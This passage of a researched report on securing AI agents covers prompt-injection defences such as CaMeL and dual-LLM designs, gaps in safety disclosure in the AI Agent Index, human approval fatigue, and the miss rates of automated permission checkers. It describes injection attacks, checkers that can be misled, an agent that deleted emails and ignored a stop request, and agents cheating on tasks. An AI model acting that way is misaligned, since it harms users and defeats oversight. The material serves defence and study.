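It could try to remove A by accepting invoices only from known suppliers. Meta suggests the same approach for its own example, an agent that answers email. This protects less than it appears to, because a criminal who has broken into the timber merchant's mailbox can send email from it. Removing B would make the agent useless, because it needs to see the orders to check invoices against them.

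That makes C the best candidate. The agent could prepare the payments and leave the clerk to release them. Or the payment tool could refuse any account that isn't on the allowlist of suppliers' verified accounts, much as Meta would let its email agent write only to trusted recipients. The allowlist has the advantage of letting the agent work overnight. An attacker could no longer get the agent to pay him, but he might get it to pay a genuine supplier twice, because it can still change things.

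Because the rule applies to each session separately, the task could also be split between two sessions. The first could read the invoice, with no access to anything else, and pass on an order number and an amount. The second, which never sees the email, could look up the order and make the payment. This works only if what passes between them is too limited to carry an instruction, as a number is. A free-text "note to accounts" would bring the untrusted text into the second session.

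Meta acknowledges the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive access, and that it fails if the user confirms everything without checking. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege. It also expects that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as background jobs where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

### Six designs that limit the damage

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents along these lines, which differ in how much of the outside text the decision-making model sees. The designs follow a stricter principle than Meta's: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

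| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into one of several fixed commands and never sees the results | Very little, as the model reads no outside text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Alter the content of a planned call, such as the account in a payment |
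| Map-reduce | A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each file and returns a narrow answer, such as a number | Falsify the answer for his own file |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; a second, without tools, reads outside text and stores its answers under labels that the first can use but not open | Falsify a stored answer |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program first, and ordinary software runs it on the outside text | Falsify a value that the program uses |
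| Context minimisation | The system deletes text once it has served its purpose, such as a customer's message after the search it led to | Influence the early steps but not the final answer |

One of their examples resembles the furniture maker's case. An agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email the details to the accounting department. In a simple design, instructions in a malicious file could lead the agent to read other files and send them to the attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice, which the attacker could have achieved by sending a fake one.

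These protections all limit what an agent can do. An action selector couldn't do the invoice agent's job, because that job is to read invoices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such limits deliberately. They think a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents that do less.

### CaMeL, step by step

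The most developed of these designs is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in spring 2025. Willison calls it the first defence he has seen whose designers claim strong guarantees. It builds on his dual LLM design, which has a flaw. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay a bill into the account printed on the invoice. The planning model never reads the invoice, so the attacker can't give it instructions. But the second model reads it, and an injection can make that model report the wrong account. The agent then follows its original plan but pays the attacker.

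CaMeL deals with both problems. First, a "privileged" model reads the clerk's request, and nothing from outside, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For the invoice agent it might look like this:

```
for file in get_attachments("last week"):
    bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find order number, amount, account", file)
    order = look_up_order(bill.order_number)
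    if bill.amount == order.amount:
        pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. When it reaches the second line, it hands the file to a "quarantined" model that has no tools and can only return values in the requested format. The grey line of text in the malicious invoice might well fool this model, but the text can't add a step to the program, because the program already exists.

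The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Anything derived from an email inherits the email's tag, so the tag on `bill.account` shows that it came from a stranger.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the call and its tags and allows or denies it. The furniture maker's policy might allow payments only to accounts from its own supplier records. The interpreter would then stop the last line of the program and could ask the clerk to approve it. A better program would take the account from the purchase order, and the payment would go through without the clerk's approval. The amount also comes from the email, so someone has to decide when the policy should accept it, for instance when it is no higher than the amount on the order.

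If the clerk's request is honest, the interpreter works as designed, and the policies are right, no injection can make the agent call a tool outside its program or send a value where the policies forbid it. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because this protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An injection can still make the values themselves false. For example, if the agent summarises an invoice for the clerk, an injection could corrupt the summary.

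### The price in completed tasks

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces the useful work an agent can do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. In their independent test, Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models. For comparison, DRIFT, another defence that restricts an agent's actions, reduced the completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

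Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. The five in that comparison were mostly small and cheap, and CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without first looking at the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and coding. That seems plausible for invoices, which look much alike, but less plausible for a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the agent can't plan its steps until it has read the mail.

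The design also uses more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a desktop computer and measured 17 tasks. The models' output rose about 35-fold, from 13,120 to 456,105 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the defended agents had up to five tries at each task, which may explain some of the increase. The cost was $5.40, or up to $18.37 with additional checks against faked screen content.

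Someone must also write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation, along with the risk that users who are constantly asked for approval will approve everything. Willison says that after two decades in application security he still has trouble thinking through access rules.

Designs that interfere less with an agent's work may turn out to be good enough. Progent limits an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE lets a sensitive value through only if it can be traced to the user. Each reduced task completion on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points. Both kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task, even against adaptive attacks. Ma and several colleagues built ROPE themselves, so another team needs to confirm its result.

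### Is trained resistance enough for ordinary tasks?

Given these drawbacks, a company could reasonably ask whether a well-trained model is enough, since employers let people open email even though people fall for scams too. OpenAI says it wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. To that end, it trained a model to attack its own browser agent. Before settling on a final version of an injection, the attacker can test it in a simulator and see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and has already sent one such update to all Atlas users.

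This approach makes financial sense for many jobs. Suppose one malicious invoice in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the furniture maker €4,180. The expected loss is about €42 per malicious invoice. If such invoices are rare, the total loss may be less than the cost of having a clerk check every payment, or of using a design that fails to finish a tenth of the work. The approach makes even more sense for jobs in which mistakes are easy to reverse, such as sorting the mailbox.

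The calculation is flawed because the attacker chooses the numbers. He can ask for €41,800 and send a hundred invoices in an afternoon. A scam that fools one clerk has to start afresh with the next, but the attacker can send the same invoice to every company whose agent runs on the same model, and it may keep working until the developer finds it and trains against it.

Ordinary tasks can be vague, which makes injections more likely to succeed. Ma and colleagues grouped requests by how much they leave to outside text. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time in the two groups of more specific requests. With the PIGuard defence installed, adaptive attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on the vaguest requests and 17.3% on the fully specified ones.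 When a user asks the agent to do whatever a document requires, an injected instruction can pass for part of the task.

OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone either. It advises Atlas users to stay logged out where they can, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. Anthropic's result of zero in the browser tests also depended on software that blocks dangerous actions. The furniture maker could sensibly trust a well-trained model to sort its mail, where the worst outcome is a misfiled message. For payments, it would still want the account check in ordinary code, which takes a few lines and works the same way on every attempt.

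## The end of 2025: which safeguards products documented

By the end of 2025, companies choosing an agent had two years of advice on which safeguards to look for, such as a sandbox, limited permissions and a way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues checked whether companies could find these safeguards in 30 widely used agents. Their AI Agent Index records what the agents' public documentation covered as of 31 December 2025, and it is the fullest evidence of how far documented practice lagged behind the advice.

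### How the Index works

They screened 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to be an agent, open to the public, and ready to use for general tasks without programming. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Claude Code qualified because people can use it for general tasks through code, but GitHub Copilot was excluded because it was too specialized for programming.

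The Index has 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 entries, covering details from the price to the emergency stop. Seven of the authors filled them in from documentation, websites, demos and company policies. Each took certain fields for every agent, so that one person could judge all the sandboxes by the same standard, and a colleague checked the entries. The authors tried some of the products' interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved.

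The AI Agent Index sent developers their draft entries on 12 December 2025 and gave them about four weeks, including Christmas and New Year, to correct errors. According to its *Further Details*, 23% responded, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The holidays probably reduced the response.

### What the documents showed

Eight of the 45 fields deal with safety and evaluation. They cover guardrails, isolation, the risks tested, internal test results, testing by outsiders, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries for these fields are empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot's agent each had information in only one.

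The total of 135 is a rough measure. Benchmark scores mostly describe what an agent can do, and an empty entry for incidents may mean that nothing went wrong. The figures for individual safeguards are more informative:

| Recommended practice | What public documents showed for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Testing the agent | 25 disclosed no internal safety results; 23 had no information on testing by outsiders |
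| Limiting access | 8 restricted the permissions and actions of their tools |
| Isolation | 9 described a sandbox or virtual machine |
| Resisting prompt injection | 7 described a defence |
| Making activity legible | 10 showed detailed records of actions with the model's reasoning; 6 showed only summarised reasoning |
| Stopping the agent | 20 described a pause or stop control |

The stop control was the best documented of these safeguards, probably because users see it on the screen and need to know how it works. But four products that can run on their own had no documented stop control: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or take an agent out of service. OpenAI had asked in its white paper for finer control, over individual categories of action.

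Safety testing is the largest gap in the documentation. The AI Agent Index counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of them disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These four have agent-specific system cards. Other developers rely on the card for the underlying model or publish nothing.

A model's card is a poor substitute for documentation of a product's own safeguards, because the tools and permissions around a model affect how it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every prompt injection tested in a restricted coding environment, but injections succeeded much more often when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. A buyer who saw only the first result would underestimate how vulnerable a browser agent built on that model is to injection.

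The count of four may be too high. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues count only two dedicated cards, those for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their sample entry for Claude Code cites sections of the card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent. Those sections do cover misuse of agents and attacks on tool use, so the count depends on how strictly one reads "agent-specific".

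Developers disclosed more about the general principles they follow. The documentation for half of the 30 agents refers to a published safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and 18 agents have a programme for reporting security flaws. Staufer and colleagues describe the combination of broad frameworks and scarce test results as a weaker form of "safety-washing". The frameworks may well guide the companies' work, but a customer can't tell from them whether a particular agent will pay a fraudulent invoice.

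### Chat, browser and enterprise agents compared

The 12 chat agents had the fewest gaps, with 42 of 96 safety entries empty (44%). Most chat assistants carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. ChatGPT Agent can reach level 4 on the five-level autonomy scale, but it works on a virtual computer with limited network access and asks before sensitive steps such as a checkout. It is the only agent in the Index that cryptographically signs its web requests. Because people use the same chat window for harmless questions and for actions on websites, they may not notice when a request has moved from one to the other.

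Of the 40 entries for the five browser agents, 24 (60%) were empty, and these agents generally operated at levels 4 and 5. This is a bad combination because browser agents are so exposed to prompt injection. The Index describes Perplexity's Comet as having the highest autonomy of all and very little safety disclosure. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing and no sandbox. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but no results for Comet itself. During 2025, security researchers found that Comet could follow commands in the text of a web page, and that a manipulated link could be used to extract data from services connected to Comet.

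Enterprise agents, the 13 products that automate work inside companies, had the largest share of empty entries, 69 of 104 (66%). But the order of enterprise and browser agents could easily change. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in February 2026, gave 64% for browser agents and 63% for enterprise agents, and the later revision of the data reversed their order. There are only five browser agents, so a single entry changes their figure by 2.5 percentage points. The gap between these two groups and the chat agents is large enough to be meaningful.

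### How enterprise platforms pass duties to their customers

Enterprise agents have so many gaps partly because their developers sell a kit for building agents. The customer chooses what starts the agent, which tools it gets and which safeguards apply. In eight of the 13 products, the customer does this by arranging blocks on a visual canvas.

Suppose the furniture maker builds its invoice agent this way. A manager links a block for "new email received" to one that reads attachments and another that sends payments. While the manager is building it, the software is at level 1 or 2, because the manager makes the decisions. Once the agent goes live, each incoming email can start it without anyone present, which may put it at level 5. The manager's choice of trigger determined the level of autonomy, without the manager having to decide on one.

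The safeguards are largely up to the manager too. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules, with little published about built-in protection. For seven of the 13 enterprise products, the documentation describes guardrails a customer can set up but no sandbox or other containment. Most platforms also leave it to the customer to tell outsiders that they are dealing with AI, so the furniture maker would have to inform its suppliers.

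HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions unless the customer changes the setting, though agents that start automatically can run without approval. Its tools mostly reach a company's internal databases, which limits the damage they can do outside the company. HubSpot also reports a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but publishes neither the method nor the results. It lists certifications such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects data, but an auditor can assess that without testing how a Breeze agent responds to a malicious email.

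There is a good case for giving customers some of these duties. Only the furniture maker knows its suppliers' bank accounts, so HubSpot or Salesforce couldn't write the allowlist for it. But the furniture maker can't inspect the model and may not know that prompt injection exists. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution. The cheesecake agent in OpenAI's white paper raises a similar problem, because each party could blame another. A platform could reduce this problem by turning the safeguards on by default, so that customers would have to choose to turn them off.

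### What an empty entry can prove

The main objection to the Index is that companies might test their agents regularly but withhold the results, for fear of helping attackers or embarrassing themselves. Staufer and colleagues accept that they may have missed internal evaluations and practices, so they used the cautious label "none found" and gave developers a chance to correct the record. They read documents only in English and Mandarin, and they warn that the low figures for Chinese developers may reflect how those companies document their work.

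A similar project's history suggests that the objection has some force. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that its team first scored ten AI companies in 2023 from public information. For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to submit reports, and the 14 that did so disclosed information they had not shared before. Some of the Agent Index's empty entries could probably be filled in the same way if more developers took part.

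Reading a product's code shows more directly which safeguards it has. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which are also in the Index. Codex had one of the most elaborate sets of safety controls, with rules for commands, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that works on three operating systems. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, only had limits on cost and on the number of steps. Its code confirmed that it had no other safety controls, which documents alone could not have established. But 23 of the 30 products in the Index are fully closed, so outsiders normally can't check them this way.

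Documents can also make a product look safer than it is. Claude Code's entry describes a sandbox for commands, but the user has to switch it on. For platforms for building agents, the Index recorded the most capable version a customer could readily set up, which may differ from what most customers run. And a documented defence may not work, as Nasr and colleagues showed for prompt injection.

The Index therefore shows that buyers could confirm a sandbox for only nine of these products at the end of 2025, not how many products lacked one. Buyers can't easily rely on a safeguard that nobody can verify. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require structured disclosure.

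### What moved in 2026

The first edition of the Index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information on capabilities and little on safety. It is little help in measuring a trend, though, because it covered 67 agents, many from academic groups, and the second edition kept only nine of the first edition's fields unchanged. The second edition, for 2025, was still the latest in June 2026, so evidence of change since then has to come from studies that measured other things.

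Barbaste and colleagues compared the code of eight agents in April and July 2026 and found that rules about an agent's behaviour were moving from the prompt text into configuration settings. This is an improvement if the scaffold enforces the settings, because an injected instruction can't override ordinary code.

Outsiders also published more test results, though mostly for models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by late 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The furniture maker could use such results to choose a model for its agent, but could not learn from them how the finished product behaves with access to a bank account.

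The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed. Each grade covers a whole company's practices, including risk assessment and whistleblowing policies. The Safety Index does not grade Salesforce, HubSpot, ServiceNow or similar sellers of enterprise agents, the group with the most gaps in the Agent Index.

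Few systems documented a requirement that an agent produce evidence before its task counts as finished. For the invoice agent, this evidence could be the bank's confirmation of each payment. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) looked at 12 public systems and found the requirement documented in only two, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and OSWorld, which is a benchmark. The paper also reviewed 52 safety incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and judged that working safeguards in the scaffold, such as permission checks and sandboxes, would have fully prevented 40 of them. That judgement was made with hindsight, and the incidents include chatbot failures such as Microsoft's Tay, but the safeguards the paper names are much the same as those missing from the Index's entries.

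Companies that use agents have started asking for this information. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners called for an "agent card", like a nutrition label, that gives an agent's autonomy level, the tools it uses and evidence of least privilege. One warned that companies were creating thousands of agents without clear accountability. Chan and colleagues had proposed a similar card in 2024, mainly for regulators and other outsiders, whereas the practitioners wanted it for their own staff, who had to decide which agents to trust.

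A survey from October 2026 suggests that many organisations also lack controls of their own. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports findings by the security vendor Salt Security, which has a commercial interest in the problem. Of the respondents, 17.5% could interrupt agents automatically and 12.5% fully tracked their agents' actions. These figures are compatible with the 20 stop controls in the Index, because a button that a clerk can press is different from a system that cuts off an agent automatically, which is what the invoice agent that works overnight needs.

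## Early 2026: whether a person should approve each action

OpenAI's 2023 white paper had left open which actions should need human approval. By early 2026, people were giving coding agents jobs with hundreds of steps, and Anthropic reported that its users approved nearly every permission request. Anthropic and OpenAI both began to offer a second AI model that answers most of these requests in the user's place.

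### How an agent asks

When the model in a coding agent requests a tool call, the scaffold checks it against a set of rules before running it. If the rules require consent, the agent pauses and shows the user the command. The user can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands. Staufer and colleagues recorded that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed permission to edit a file, run a command or read anything outside the folder it started in.

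Codex asks for approval less often because it works in a sandbox. OpenAI offers three common settings. Under "on-request", Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks only before going outside it, for example to reach the internet. Under "untrusted", it asks before any command outside a trusted set, and under "never" it doesn't ask at all.

Browser agents need a different rule, since a click can open a menu or make a purchase. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company sorted the actions of Operator, an early browser agent, by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse them. OpenAI trained the model to ask before it completed any action that changed the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. Operator refused banking transactions, and on email sites it paused whenever the user looked at another page.

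OpenAI first ran the model without these safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors, and the user could have reversed 8 of them within minutes. The other 5 included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The company estimated that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, but the user still has to notice the error when asked to confirm.

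Google's Chrome browser combines fixed rules with the model's judgement, as Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Ordinary code checks each site against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent goes there. For payments, messages and other consequential steps, the agent "will try to pause". The fixed check is more dependable, because a model can fail to ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting her emails anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

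### Why users approve almost everything

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who studies each one will also approve 97.

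An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

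The 13.6% figure may be too low for people guarding their own files, because the testers had no project to protect and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval. The decline during the session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

Yan found a much higher rate among people who don't work in software. Her 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of such actions. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they read plain descriptions instead of code, or because they answered only 18 requests.

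Plain descriptions of what a command will do probably help, because the command itself often doesn't make this clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and identified user review as a factor in 105. In 31 of the reports, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval.

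In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle agents' requests for approval. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Older research on automation calls the same problem "misuse", meaning relying on a system more than it deserves. Studies of security warnings also found that people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times.

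Frequent requests can also lead users to abandon approval altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all approval requests switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with the word "python". That permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

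### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise agents in real use. It draws on complete Claude Code sessions and on 998,481 individual tool calls by customers' own agents. A Claude model classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops, and the median was 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Claude Code also asked for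 clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversee agents, but shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It therefore opposed rules that would require a person to approve every action, and said regulators should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

The data are compatible with this reading but don't establish it. A turn that runs without approvals may contain many more actions, so a user can interrupt more turns and still check a smaller share of what the agent does. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. Such interruptions improve the work but don't show that users catch dangerous actions. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people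 can test it before release. Some other actions, such as making a payment, can't be tested first.

A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the tool calls made by customers' agents. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper bound because the classifier tended to detect human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, a person could review every irreversible action and receive very few requests.

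### Three answers and what they cost

Suppose the furniture maker's agent now also sorts the mailbox and drafts replies, and takes 400 actions a day. Eight of these (2%) are payments, which the company can't easily reverse. The rest are searches, drafts and filing.

The strictest answer is that the clerk should approve every consequential action, defined as broadly as in Claude Code's original settings. If all 400 daily actions count and each takes her 10 seconds, she spends about 67 minutes a day on approvals. Ten seconds is a fair guess, as Yan's participants took about eight. The advantage is that nobody has to predict which action will do harm. The clerk might see the agent searching for payroll files long before it pays anyone. Anthropic concedes that its automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who reviews every action carefully. However, few clerks would still be reading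 carefully by the 300th request.

A second answer is for the agent to ask for approval only before irreversible or high-stakes actions. The clerk then has eight payments to approve, which takes 80 seconds at ten seconds each. If she spent a minute on each, she would have time to compare the account number with the supplier's records and would finish in eight minutes.

There is some evidence that people take such requests more seriously. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions, although many of the rejected plans may just have been poor ideas. But in Yan's experiment, a second group of participants had only 10 requests to answer instead of 18, because a model approved the plainly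 harmless actions, and they blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than the people who answered all 18. Eighteen requests are hardly enough to tire anyone, so the experiment may understate the benefit of having fewer requests over a full working day.

This approach also fails when the agent doesn't recognise that it should ask. If it asks in 92% of the cases where it should, as Operator did, about three payments in a five-day week will go through without approval. Nearly all of them will be correct, but one could be the fraudulent invoice.

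The third answer is to let an automated check decide while the clerk watches and can interrupt. In an illustrative example from OpenAI's use of Codex, the agent stopped for a person three times in 10,000 actions. At that rate, the clerk would see a request about once every eight days. However, she can interrupt only what she has time to notice. She can stop an agent that is misfiling two hundred emails, but a payment is over in a second, so nearly all the protection for payments has to come from the automated check.

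### What the automatic checks miss

Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that replaces the human approver. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tools' results, which may contain injected instructions. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a second pass reasons about it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

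The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases of overstepping, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

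Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, came out in April 2026 and reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and Auto-review checked the other 720. It refused seven, and Codex found a safer alternative for four. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can mislead the reviewer, and that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Chrome has a "critic" model that can veto any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic is wrong.

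The least favourable results come from outside these companies. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code with deliberately vague requests. A user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying whose, although only the user's own were meant to go. The checkers approved most of the actions that went too far:

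| Who checked | What they checked | Share missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code's classifier | Dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% | Anthropic |
| Human testers | The same commands | 86% | Anthropic |
| Codex's reviewer | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 10% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | Actions outside the scope of a vague request | 54%, 93%, 80% | Yang and colleagues |
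| The same three | The same actions, with the scope stated | 8%, 20–26%, 20% | Yang and colleagues |

The results of the company tests and the outside one differed because 132 of the 143 actions that went too far in the outside test broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. A checker can't enforce a rule it has never seen, and a person who didn't know the user wouldn't have done much better. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help, but adding one sentence that stated the limits did, for instance that the agent may delete only test files that belong to Alex. The checkers then also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents received these limits from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

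The furniture maker should therefore tell its agent to pay only last week's invoices, and only into accounts in the supplier records, whichever checker it uses. It also has good reason to keep having the clerk approve payments. A checker that misses one bad action in ten is far better than a person who has stopped reading, but eight requests a day are few enough for the clerk to read. Anthropic made automatic mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex also still asks the user before it operates another app on the computer. In practice, both companies combine the second and third answers.

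### Who decides what can't be undone

Any rule about irreversible actions depends on someone deciding which actions are irreversible. Developers already do much of this. Google wrote Chrome's list of sensitive sites, and OpenAI (2025) trained Operator's new model on the company's own boundaries for when to ask for approval. This spares users the work, but a developer doesn't know which of the furniture maker's folders are backed up.

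Users know more about their own circumstances but tend to postpone the decision. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When later asked to approve actions they had not requested, they approved two thirds of them. They blocked less than either of the other groups.

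A model can sort actions by reading the tools' descriptions. Yan also tested this by simulating a ban on each category of action, and the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in banned categories. A model also can't predict from a description what a tool will do in a particular place. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears temporary files before rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another a settings file makes it delete the source code and its whole history.

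Their solution, Caper, evaluates a command's effect instead of its text. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment and runs the command in a sandbox without network access. A model then checks a short report of what changed to determine whether the user's task allows it. If not, Caper restores the saved copy. Of 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm under Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% under six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks.

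This makes many irreversible actions reversible, but only on the agent's own machine. Caper can restore a deleted folder, but it can't recall an email or a bank transfer. However, emails and transfers are the easiest actions to recognise in advance. For example, the furniture maker's payment tool only makes payments, so ordinary code can require the clerk's approval every time the agent calls it.

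Reversible actions that prepare an irreversible one are harder to sort. If the agent entered false bank details for a supplier, the clerk could correct them until the next payment. After that, the money would be gone, and she might have approved the payment herself because the account matched the company's records. The furniture maker should therefore require approval for changes to those records as well.

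## January to June 2026: the first government guidance and where it agrees

In the first half of 2026, governments began to publish general advice for organisations that use AI agents. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. In May, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published "Careful adoption of agentic AI services". In June, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published an addendum on agents to its security guidelines.

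Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. For example, a company would still be accountable if its agent sent a payment to the wrong recipient.

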